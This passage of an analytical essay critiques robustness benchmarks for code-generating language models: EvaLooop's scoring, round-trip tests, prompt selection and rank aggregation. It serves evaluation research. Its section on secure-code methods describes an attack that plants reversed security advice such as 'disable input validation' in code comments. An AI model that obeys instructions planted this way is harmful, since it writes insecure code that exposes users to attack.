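2. Software runs the tests. If the program fails any of them, the loop ends for this task.
3. If the program passes, the same model summarises it in English.
4. The summary replaces the request, and the next loop begins.

The process stops after at most ten loops. In the published examples, the sample test stays in the prompt throughout, so the model always receives the function's name.

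In one example, o3-mini has to write a program that checks whether a list forms a full sequence of consecutive integers "without any duplicates". By the fourth loop, the model has summarised the task as checking whether the list contains an unbroken sequence from its minimum to its maximum. Its program then accepts `[1,2,2,3]`, which the earlier prompt rules out. Fang and colleagues call the two prompts equivalent, but the model dropped the condition about duplicates while summarising, then wrote a reasonable program for the changed task.

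### Average Sustainable Loops

Let $n_i$ be the number of tasks whose last success comes in loop $i$, $N$ the number of tasks and $M$ the maximum number of loops, here ten. The score, called Average Sustainable Loops (ASL), is

$$\text{ASL}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i\,i^2.$$

Dividing by $N$ averages over tasks, and dividing by $M$ keeps the result between 0 and 10. The square gives later loops more weight, so the score is not an average number of loops, despite its name. A task that survives all ten loops contributes 10 to the average, one that survives five contributes 2.5, and one that fails at the start contributes 0.

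A later version adds a similarity factor, for which GPT-4-turbo compares the prompts at the point of failure. Fang and colleagues added it to distinguish a model that fails after a tiny change from one that fails only after the prompt has changed a lot.

Fang and colleagues used this version to rank 96 models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. The models they name date from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek-V3 came fifth, o3-mini sixth and GPT-4o-mini tenth, while GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, came 44th and Mixtral-8x22B 61st. Of the 96 models, 88 placed differently than in a ranking by accuracy in the first loop (the paper's conclusion says 85). The largest moves were 29 places down and 12 up. The researchers infer that initial skill is distinct from lasting stability, and that training after the initial phase matters more for stability than size does.

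The number of models that change rank is weak evidence for the first claim, because many adjacent models in a list of 96 have nearly equal scores. Ten of the 13 models from the attack comparison rank differently by ASL than by clean accuracy, yet Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is 0.91.

### How much of the score is clean accuracy?

The formula explains why the two rankings are so close. Let $S_i$ be the share of tasks that survive at least $i$ loops. Leaving the similarity factor aside, the score equals

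$$\text{ASL}=\frac{S_1+3S_2+5S_3+\dots+19S_{10}}{10}.$$

$S_1$ is clean accuracy, and no later share can exceed it. A model's ASL therefore can't be more than ten times its clean accuracy, however stable the model is.

Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and keeps all 60 for ten loops. It scores 6.0. Another solves 85, loses 15 of them after the fifth loop and keeps 70 to the end. It scores

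$$\frac{70\cdot 100+15\cdot 25}{10\cdot 100}\approx 7.4.$$

The second model ranks higher although it lost more than a sixth of the tasks it had solved and the first lost none. This order doesn't rank the models by stability, though it may be right for somebody who wants working programs. Fang and colleagues consider it a strength that the score balances all stages. Their example is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which did better than o3-mini in the last three loops but still scored lower because it started weaker.

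Dividing each of the 13 scores by its ceiling gives roughly the share of possible credit each model kept. Eleven models kept between 89% and 97%. By this measure, o3-mini falls from second place to seventh and OpenCoder-8B-Instruct rises from eighth to fourth, although the two differ by less than one percentage point.

The ceiling also depends on the benchmark's original wording. Codestral's clean accuracy of 60.7% limits its ASL to about 6.1. It solved 70.6% of the labelled prompts, so its ASL could have reached up to 7.1 if the same loop had started from those.

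### One instruction, six wordings

EvaLooop has no external attack, but it must instruct the model to summarise its program. Fang and colleagues tried five other wordings of that instruction on the 13 models. These are the results for the three models whose scores changed most, with GPT-4.1 for comparison.

| Model | Baseline | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
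| GPT-4.1 | 7.36 | 7.48 | 7.37 | 7.43 | 7.45 | 7.35 |
| OpenCoder-8B-Instruct | 6.49 | 6.24 | 6.75 | 6.78 | 2.91 | 6.09 |
| deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 | 5.42 | 5.80 | 5.57 | 2.43 | 4.97 | 5.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.64 | 2.68 | 3.47 | 2.07 | 1.58 | 5.19 |

OpenCoder leads the deepseek model by more than four points with the third wording but trails it by two with the fourth. Fang and colleagues called this kind of reversal a paradox when attacks produced it, and one of the two models in their case was the same. OpenCoder had lost at most two points of accuracy under each of the three attacks, so the loop revealed a sensitivity that the attacks had not. The reverse happened with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It ranks fifth by ASL, and its scores show no sign of the 21.7 points it lost under verbose instructions.

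Faulty measurement could also explain some of these collapses. If one wording leads a model to add headings or code to its summary, the software may have trouble with the next answer.

Fang and colleagues nevertheless report a Spearman coefficient of 0.951 as proof that the framework is reliable. It compares the baseline ranking with each model's average rank over the five other wordings. OpenCoder fell from eighth place to twelfth under one wording, but averaging hides most of that fall because its average rank is 9.6. The same procedure also makes the attacks look reliable, with a coefficient of 0.97 between the ranking by clean accuracy and each model's average rank by accuracy under the three attacks.

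Attacked accuracy is the right score for this comparison because it includes initial accuracy, as ASL does. Comparing the loop's 0.951 with the low coefficients for rankings by drop would unfairly favor the loop. Pairwise agreement is somewhat higher for the loop, at 0.91 to 0.98 between rankings from its six wordings, compared with 0.84 to 0.97 between rankings from the attacks. But six ways of asking for a summary probably differ less from one another than attacks that use capitals, labels and a paragraph of extra instructions.

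Clean accuracy also helps keep the loop's rankings consistent across wordings. When each score is divided by its ceiling, the coefficients between the baseline and the five other wordings fall to between 0.57 and 0.93. Noise among closely matched models accounts for part of the fall, as it does in the rankings by drop.

A second check varied the sampling temperature and gave 0.974, again after averaging. Some individual scores fell considerably. CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, for example, fell from 6.34 to 4.78 at the highest temperature. A drop would be expected because a model must succeed ten times in a row, and its answers become more random as the temperature rises.

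### Choices inside the score

The squared weight can also change a ranking. In an earlier version of the test, which covered 17 models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct tied with GPT-4.1 at 7.418 on a plain average of the loops survived, behind o3-mini, o4-mini, o1 and o1-mini. With squared weights, Qwen came second. Fang and colleagues defend the square because Qwen's accuracy declined less over the ten loops than its rivals' did, and they wanted the score to reflect this. That preference is reasonable, but it means they judged the weighting by whether it produced the ranking they thought correct.

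The result did not hold in the later version, where GPT-4.1 scores 7.36 and Qwen 7.25. OpenCoder, which ranked below Codestral in the earlier version, now leads it by a full point. The similarity factor is very unlikely to be the cause, since the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini differ by at most 0.003 between the versions. Something else must have changed for the open models, perhaps the software that ran them. The gaps between the top models are also small. If two models had opposite results on a tenth of the tasks, one surviving all ten loops and the other none, the margin of error on the difference in ASL would be about 0.3, more than the gap between o3-mini and Qwen.

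The use of GPT-4-turbo as the judge could also affect the ranking, because OpenAI made both it and several of the ranked models. Three software engineering experts checked 100 of its similarity judgements and agreed with 92%. This agreement and the tiny effect on those four scores suggest that the judge does little harm to the ranking.

Choosing a different loop matters more. Fang and colleagues also had models translate programs from Python through PHP, Ruby, JavaScript and Perl and back to Python, and accuracy fell by 32 to 54 points. GPT-4.1 beat o3-mini in this chain (2.89 against 2.83) but not in the summary loop. CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat had a higher ASL than Codestral and deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 in the summary loop, but it finished the translation chain with fewer correct programs than either.

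### IdentityChain and Round-Trip Correctness

Feeding a model's output back to it is an older idea than EvaLooop. *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced IdentityChain, which also alternates between code and descriptions. It checks whether each new program gives the same outputs as the one before, including error messages, so a model can be self-consistent while repeating a mistake.

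Fang and colleagues object that this rewards models for being consistently wrong. On MBPP task 119, for example, a model wrote the same faulty search twice. The objection applies to one of IdentityChain's scores but not to its "strong self-consistency", which also requires the first program to be correct. Fang and colleagues also describe IdentityChain as a single round trip, but Min and colleagues define chains of any length and report results after five steps. Strong self-consistency after several steps is almost the same quantity as the surviving share $S_i$ in EvaLooop.

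IdentityChain differs mainly in reporting initial accuracy and stability separately. In *Beyond Accuracy*, GPT-4 solved 74.8% of the HumanEval tasks (with extended tests) at the first attempt, and GPT-3.5 solved 71.8%. After five steps, those figures had fallen to 63.8% and 40.5%. The round trip revealed a difference between the two models that clean accuracy had barely shown. It also reversed the order of two versions of CodeLlama-13B. The base version fell from 35.6% to 9.8%, while the instruction-tuned version fell from 30.7% to 17.8%.

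In IdentityChain, Min and colleagues rename every function `func` after the first step, so a model can't guess the task from a name such as `has_close_elements`. EvaLooop's examples keep the original name, so a model working from a poor summary might recover the task from the name and the sample test, or recall a memorised solution. This weakens the suggestion by Fang and colleagues that a high ASL indicates understanding instead of memorisation.

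The tests also differ in how they handle repetition. When a model always gives its most probable answer, an identical summary produces an identical program, so every later loop repeats the last. IdentityChain stops at that point, but EvaLooop continues, so a model that settles on one phrasing after two loops gets credit for eight more without being tested on any new wording.

Round-Trip Correctness has a different purpose, which is to test models on real projects without paying people to write task descriptions (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024, *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*). The model describes a piece of working code, the software deletes that code, and the model has to restore it from the description. Unit tests check the result. Across seven models, the share of successful round trips correlated with ordinary pass@1 at 0.90 on HumanEval and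 0.81 on a set of data science tasks.

This agreement supports the goal of Allamanis and colleagues, who want a measure of ability that takes fewer resources, but it also means that a round trip used to rank robustness may mostly measure ability again. Allamanis and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests two skills together, describing code and writing it, and that a model could pass by copying the code into its description. They cap descriptions at 128 characters to limit the advantage of wordy models.

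They include a control that would be useful in EvaLooop. It replaces the description with the comment "TODO: Implement." to measure how much the real description helped. On HumanEval, Gemini Nano 2 restored 18.9% of the programs with its own descriptions and about 15% without any. Replacing EvaLooop's summary with only the sample test would similarly show how many loops a model can complete without relying on its own description.

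### What a high score means

Fang and colleagues argue that text written by the model itself is the relevant variation for agents, because an agent repeatedly works from its own earlier output. Typos inserted by a program are more artificial. They therefore advise agent developers to choose models by ASL instead of pass@1.

The argument has some merit, since agents do write plans and notes and act on them later. But an agent usually has the original request and the existing code, and it can read a failed test and try again. EvaLooop discards the request and the code in every loop and ends at the first failure. It is more like a chain of workers who each see only the previous worker's summary than like one agent repairing a program.

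The inputs are not neutral just because the models write them. Fang and colleagues collected 46 harmful rewordings from the failures of 27 closed models, and they call these rewordings adversarial. In 19 of them, the summary prescribes a method, such as Kadane's algorithm for finding the largest sum, where the original only stated the goal. Another 17 use more formal or wordy language, and ten change a definition or drop a hint, such as the advice to use a regular expression. A model that tends to name algorithms in its summaries gets a harder test than one that describes goals. Giving every model the same summaries would remove this difference, but the summaries would then be an external attack.

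GPT-5.2 classified the causes of 5,487 failures from the second loop onwards. In 62.7% of them, the summary still described the original task, but the model being tested failed to write a correct program from it. These are failures of robustness in the usual sense, since only the wording had changed. In the other 37.3%, the summary had changed the task, so the program may have correctly done the altered task. A company that uses a model only to write code from its programmers' requests has little reason to count this second group of failures against the model.

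ASL therefore measures how many exercises a model can solve as originally worded and then keep solving from its own descriptions, with extra weight on the later loops. It suits work in which the next step receives only a model's summary. It doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct or deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 copes better with changes other people make to a prompt.

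## What would a fair comparison require?

EvaLooop removes the external attack, but its ranking still depends on the wording of its summary instruction. Every robustness test involves similar choices. A comparison can still be fair if researchers base these choices on a stated use of the models and make them before seeing any results.

### Decide who changes the input

Operational robustness (to ordinary variation) and adversarial robustness (to a deliberate attacker) need different scores.

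In everyday use, a wording that appears in one request in a thousand should count for a thousandth of the score. Let $w_j$ be the share of requests that arrive in form $j$, with the plain prompt as one of the forms, and let $a_j$ be a model's accuracy on that form. The accuracy a user can expect is

$$\sum_j w_j a_j.$$

In the 13-model experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct leads deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 by 11.6 points on plain prompts and trails it by 9.3 on verbose ones. If a company uses only a mix of plain and verbose prompts, Qwen solves more of them unless over 55% are verbose. That threshold would be higher if some prompts were in capitals or had labels.

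An attacker can use the rarest wording every time, so the right score is worst-case accuracy, the share of tasks a model solves under every wording the attacker can choose, however common each wording is. Suppose an attacker can put each request in capitals or make it verbose. Qwen fails 24.1% of the tasks in capitals and 45.5% of the verbose ones. Even if those failures never overlap, it solves 30.4% of the tasks both ways. The deepseek model solves only 29.1% in capitals, so its worst-case accuracy can't be higher than that. If the published scores are accurate, Qwen does better against this attacker.

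Weights that reflect everyday use are hard to find. Chen and colleagues objected that the random perturbations in earlier tests may never occur in practice, but their survey of programmers didn't measure how often each kind of variation occurs.

Paul and colleagues set out to measure everyday robustness, but their distance score also doesn't account for how often people would use each wording. A single wording that hardly anybody would use can therefore determine the result for a task. Their software replaces words with others that appear in similar contexts. In one example, it changes "a specified character", meaning a symbol in a text, to "a specified protagonist". They keep such variants on purpose because people do choose wrong words, but few programmers would make this mistake.

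The tasks need weights too. As tasks became more complex, all four models tested failed on variants closer to the original, and they were less robust on multi-threading and data structures than on arrays and strings. A company that writes multi-threaded software would learn little from a test of array exercises. The company could estimate both sets of weights from a sample of its own requests.

### Decide which failure matters

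A program can do its job and still contain a security hole. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 149 papers on AI systems for code and found that functional tests often miss insecure output and that the field lacks standard security datasets.

Several methods try to make models write safer code, and their developers have usually measured security and correctness separately. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods under the same attacks. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, a set of numbers placed before the prompt. SafeCoder trains the model further on examples of secure code. PromSec has a model write a program, repairs the weaknesses an analyser finds, turns the repaired program into a better prompt, and repeats the process.

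One attack reverses security advice in the comments, so that "validate inputs" becomes "disable input validation". The other rewrites comments as informal questions from a student. The table shows percentage scores for the same programs from two methods. CodeQL, a static analyser, looks for known dangerous patterns without running the code. The unit tests run each program and check both its function and its security.

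| Method | CodeQL, original | CodeQL, reversed advice | CodeQL, student style | Tests, original | Tests, reversed advice | Tests, student style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 71.8 | 37.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Under the student-style attack, ranking the methods by how much their scores drop gives exactly opposite orders for CodeQL and the tests. PromSec gains a point on CodeQL, while SafeCoder loses 27.5. On the tests, SafeCoder loses 1.7 points and PromSec loses 8.5. But SafeCoder's test score was already very low before the attack, and PromSec still has the highest share of programs that pass.

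PromSec's programs pass CodeQL's checks so often partly because many of them don't work. On the original prompts, 60% failed to run properly. One crashed immediately because it called a function that didn't exist on the object it received, yet CodeQL, Bandit (a second analyser) and GPT-4o all classified it as secure.

Tessa and colleagues also publish a combined score that supposedly requires every analyser and the tests to agree. That score can't be right as described, because it is higher than the score for the tests alone (15.5% against 13.3% for PromSec on the original prompts). The test-only score is safer to use.

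In a companion paper, *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), the same group explains why earlier results for these methods aren't comparable. SVEN's developers used CodeQL on 60 scenarios of their own, while PromSec's used other analysers on different data. An 80% security rate therefore means something different in each case. The paper also cites the developers of CodeGuard+, another method, who found that 71.91% of SVEN's programs were secure but only 29.14% were both secure and correct.

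Even under the same attacks, the three methods ran on different models: SVEN on CodeGen, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table therefore compares complete systems. To compare the methods themselves, researchers would have to apply them to the same model, which isn't always possible because SVEN and SafeCoder need access to a model's parameters.

The attack with reversed advice also shows why the type of attacker and the definition of failure should be decided together. A secure model should ignore "disable input validation" if a stranger planted it in a shared file, but if the user wrote the comment, a model that obeys has arguably done its job. Readers can interpret the scores Tessa and colleagues report because they state both choices. They assume an attacker who can only submit text and read the answers, and they count insecure code as a failure even if it works.

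### Fix the prompts, attacks and scores in advance

Researchers who try many prompts and report only the best one will overstate a model's performance, even if they don't mean to. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured how much this can change a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Some of these models accept a short instruction, and the leaderboard lets developers choose their own.

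Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had language models write about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 tasks, checked the instructions by hand, and ran six embedding models on all of them. They then recalculated the leaderboard for different ways of choosing the instructions.

bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instruction for each task and the other models kept their defaults. Any of the six models could come first when it was given its best instructions and the other five were given their worst, including bge-small, which was last by default. The second case could happen in a paper whose authors choose every prompt, but not on a leaderboard where developers choose only for their own models.

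Most of the six models had published scores above the median for the 40 instructions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", and note that a developer may do it innocently by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development. Some published scores were far too low because the default instruction suited the model badly. The models are small (up to 0.6 billion parameters) and none writes code, so the size of the effect may be different for code-generating models.

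Choosing the best of several equivalent prompts raises any model's score if its results vary between them. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 40 prompts will score about 4.3 points above the average. That is enough to move a model up several places on a leaderboard where scores are close.

Robustness tests give developers more ways to select favourable results. A developer can leave out an unfavourable attack or start from a poor original prompt. Choosing the best original prompt raises clean accuracy but also increases the drop in accuracy under attack, so a poor prompt can make the model look more robust.

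A fair comparison also requires a scoring rule set in advance. Chen and Sun (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined three benchmarks that test how well agents make software run faster. They found that the ranking of public submissions depends heavily on each benchmark's rule for turning running times into a score. When they reran the reference solutions on different machines, only 11 of the 140 solutions on SWE-Perf met the benchmark's requirements every time. Researchers should therefore check the tasks before using them to compare models.

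*ReCode* is a good example of fixed rules. Its altered versions come from set random seeds, as Yang describes, and every model is tested on the same ones. However, a developer can train on a fixed set once it is public. Researchers could avoid this by publishing the generation method and the number of seeds beforehand, then drawing new examples for each round of testing.

### Check the meaning and the template

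Some altered prompts change the task, so people should read at least a sample of each kind of alteration, without knowing how the models did on it, and discard the kinds that often change the task.

In one example from *Position*, the original comment in a web program asks for "a command to get the userinfo". The student-style version asks how to use a particular Python module "to run a shell command" that retrieves information based on a name from a web request. Tessa and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but the second is more specific and points towards the weakness the task tests for, which is letting a visitor's input reach the shell. Rewordings like this may account for some of the fall in SafeCoder's security rate from 89.0% to 86.3% over the whole set of student-style prompts.

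Each model should also receive its prompts in the template its developer recommends. Otherwise the test may measure a formatting mistake that no competent user would make. In their audit, Tessa and colleagues loaded the published versions of SVEN and SafeCoder with the official templates and settings. To check the setup, evaluators can first run the unaltered tasks and compare the result with the developer's published score. If a model then collapses under one attack, as deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 did with labels, they should read its raw answers before ranking it.

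This step seems to conflict with the previous one, since a developer who may choose a template can also tune it. The conflict disappears if each developer names one template before the test and uses it for every task. Perturbations then change only the user's request. A study of templates can vary them, but it should report those results separately.

### Use shared attacks and tailored ones

A fair comparison needs two tests, with their results reported in separate columns. One runs every model on the same altered prompts, and the other searches for altered prompts that make each model fail. Both are needed because the shared prompts can miss a model's main weakness, while the searches test each model on different text.

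The search on each model should have the same permitted changes, the same maximum number of queries and the same information about the model. The number of queries used can differ, because a search that stops at the first failure will take longer on a more robust model. In the experiments by Paul and colleagues, which stop this way, Gemini Pro needed 15.2 queries per task on average and Llama 2 needed 14.1. If one model reveals its internal scores and another returns only text, the main comparison should use only text for both. Results from a stronger search that uses the scores can go in a footnote or an extra column.

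Tessa and colleagues follow this rule in one half of their audit and not in the other. In the comparison above, all three methods face the same two attacks. In an earlier part, SVEN and SafeCoder face four attacks each and PromSec faces nine, because PromSec repairs code while the others complete it. A worst result out of nine will tend to be worse than a worst result out of four, so those figures wouldn't support a worst-case ranking. (PromSec's security rate happened to rise under all nine, but Bandit alone supplied that rate, and PromSec uses Bandit to decide when a program is finished.)

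### Report the whole result

Researchers should report clean accuracy, the drop under attack and margins of error together. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 all lose accuracy on HumanEval under most types of noise, which is evidence that strong commercial models remain sensitive to altered prompts. But if the noise changes the outcome on 6% of HumanEval's tasks, the margin of error on a small drop is about 3.7 points.

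Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a different seed would give different programs. Tessa and colleagues ran SVEN and SafeCoder once, on the grounds that the same seed always gives the same programs. SafeCoder's fall from 3.0% to 2.8% under reversed advice is a difference of one or two programs out of 670.

A fair comparison would also count missing, faulty and insecure programs separately, so that readers can see which problem an attack caused. Under the student-style attack, SafeCoder produced a program in only 45.7% of cases, compared with 73.4% on the original prompts. Tessa and colleagues count every missing program as a failure, so the CodeQL rate falls from 64.8% to 37.3%. If they had left out the missing programs, it would have fallen only from 88% to 82%.

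### Three attacks, three winners

Even after careful testing, evaluators must decide how to combine the results of several attacks into one ranking. Suppose three models have the same clean accuracy and lose the following numbers of accuracy points under each attack.

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 20 | 8.0 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9 |
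| C | 1 | 12 | 12 | 8.3 | 12 |

A is the most robust model when judged by the mean, and B is when judged by the largest drop. A third method compares the models in pairs and counts the attacks on which each does better. A beats B on attacks 1 and 2, B beats C on attacks 2 and 3, and C beats A on attacks 1 and 3, so this method produces no winner.

Averaging each model's rank over the attacks doesn't help, because all three come first once, second once and third once. Adding a fourth model can break this tie, even if it is a poor one. Suppose D loses 1.5, 13 and 21 points. Nobody should choose D over C, because it does worse on every attack, but it comes between C and A on the first attack and last on the other two. C's average rank is still 2, while A and B now average 2.33, so adding D has made C the winner.

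Both problems occur with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies HELM MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects that also includes data on how long models take and how much they write. These are three models' results in formal logic, where higher accuracy and lower time and length are better.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
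|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. When they averaged ranks, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of the 16 models, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

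The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no clever voting rule can avoid every such problem. His theorem applies to rules that combine several orderings of at least three candidates. Here the candidates are models and each attack supplies an ordering. Suppose we want a rule that produces a consistent ranking from any possible set of orderings and meets these conditions:

- If every attack puts one model above another, so does the final ranking.
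- The order of two models depends only on how the attacks order those two.
- No single attack always decides the result.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all these conditions. Comparing each pair of models by how many attacks each one wins fails because it can produce a cycle, and averaging ranks fails the second condition.

With three models and no ties, counting attacks won can't produce a cycle if at least one model never comes last. In the invented example, each model comes last once. Gordienko and colleagues tested a more general condition called single-peakedness. It requires that the models can be placed on a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. Attacks might meet this condition if they differed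 only in how strongly they tested the same weakness, but capitals and verbose instructions seem unlikely to meet it.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean or the largest drop, because they use the size of each drop as well as the order. But using sizes requires a decision about how to weigh drops from different attacks. A plain mean treats a point lost to typos as being as bad as a point lost to misleading comments, while the largest drop counts only the attack that hurts a model most. No experiment can determine which is right, because the answer depends on how people will use the model and how much they mind each kind of failure.

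### Rank only the pairs that the evidence separates

Researchers can avoid this decision by publishing a profile with one column for each attack, and ranking one model above another only when it does at least as well under every stated attack. A, B and C would then stay unranked relative to one another, while C would rank above D.

The rule has to allow for noise. The strict version requires a lead larger than the margin of error under every attack. A looser version could allow ties, but a small, noisy test can easily miss a real difference. To count two models as tied, researchers should choose a tolerance beforehand, such as two points, and show that the margin of error rules out a larger deficit.

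With a margin of 4.4 points, the strict rule ranks 42 of the 78 pairs in the 13-model experiment by attacked accuracy. For example, o3-mini ranks above Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which ranks above Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 also ranks below o3-mini, but the rule can't rank it against Qwen or Llama because its order with each reverses between attacks. The rule also can't rank the six models with the highest clean accuracy against one another.

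Unranked pairs may not help someone who has to choose one model, but stated weights can combine each model's results into a single number. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposes a way to rank systems according to the user's preferences. In the invented example, suppose a buyer expects 40% of altered requests to resemble attack 1, 40% attack 2 and 20% attack 3. The weighted drops are 5.6 points for A, 7.6 for C and 9.0 for B, so A is the best choice. B is best with shares of 20%, 20% and 60%, and C is best with 80%, 10% and 10%. If the weights appear beside the ranking, a buyer with different needs can change them and recalculate the ranking from the profile.
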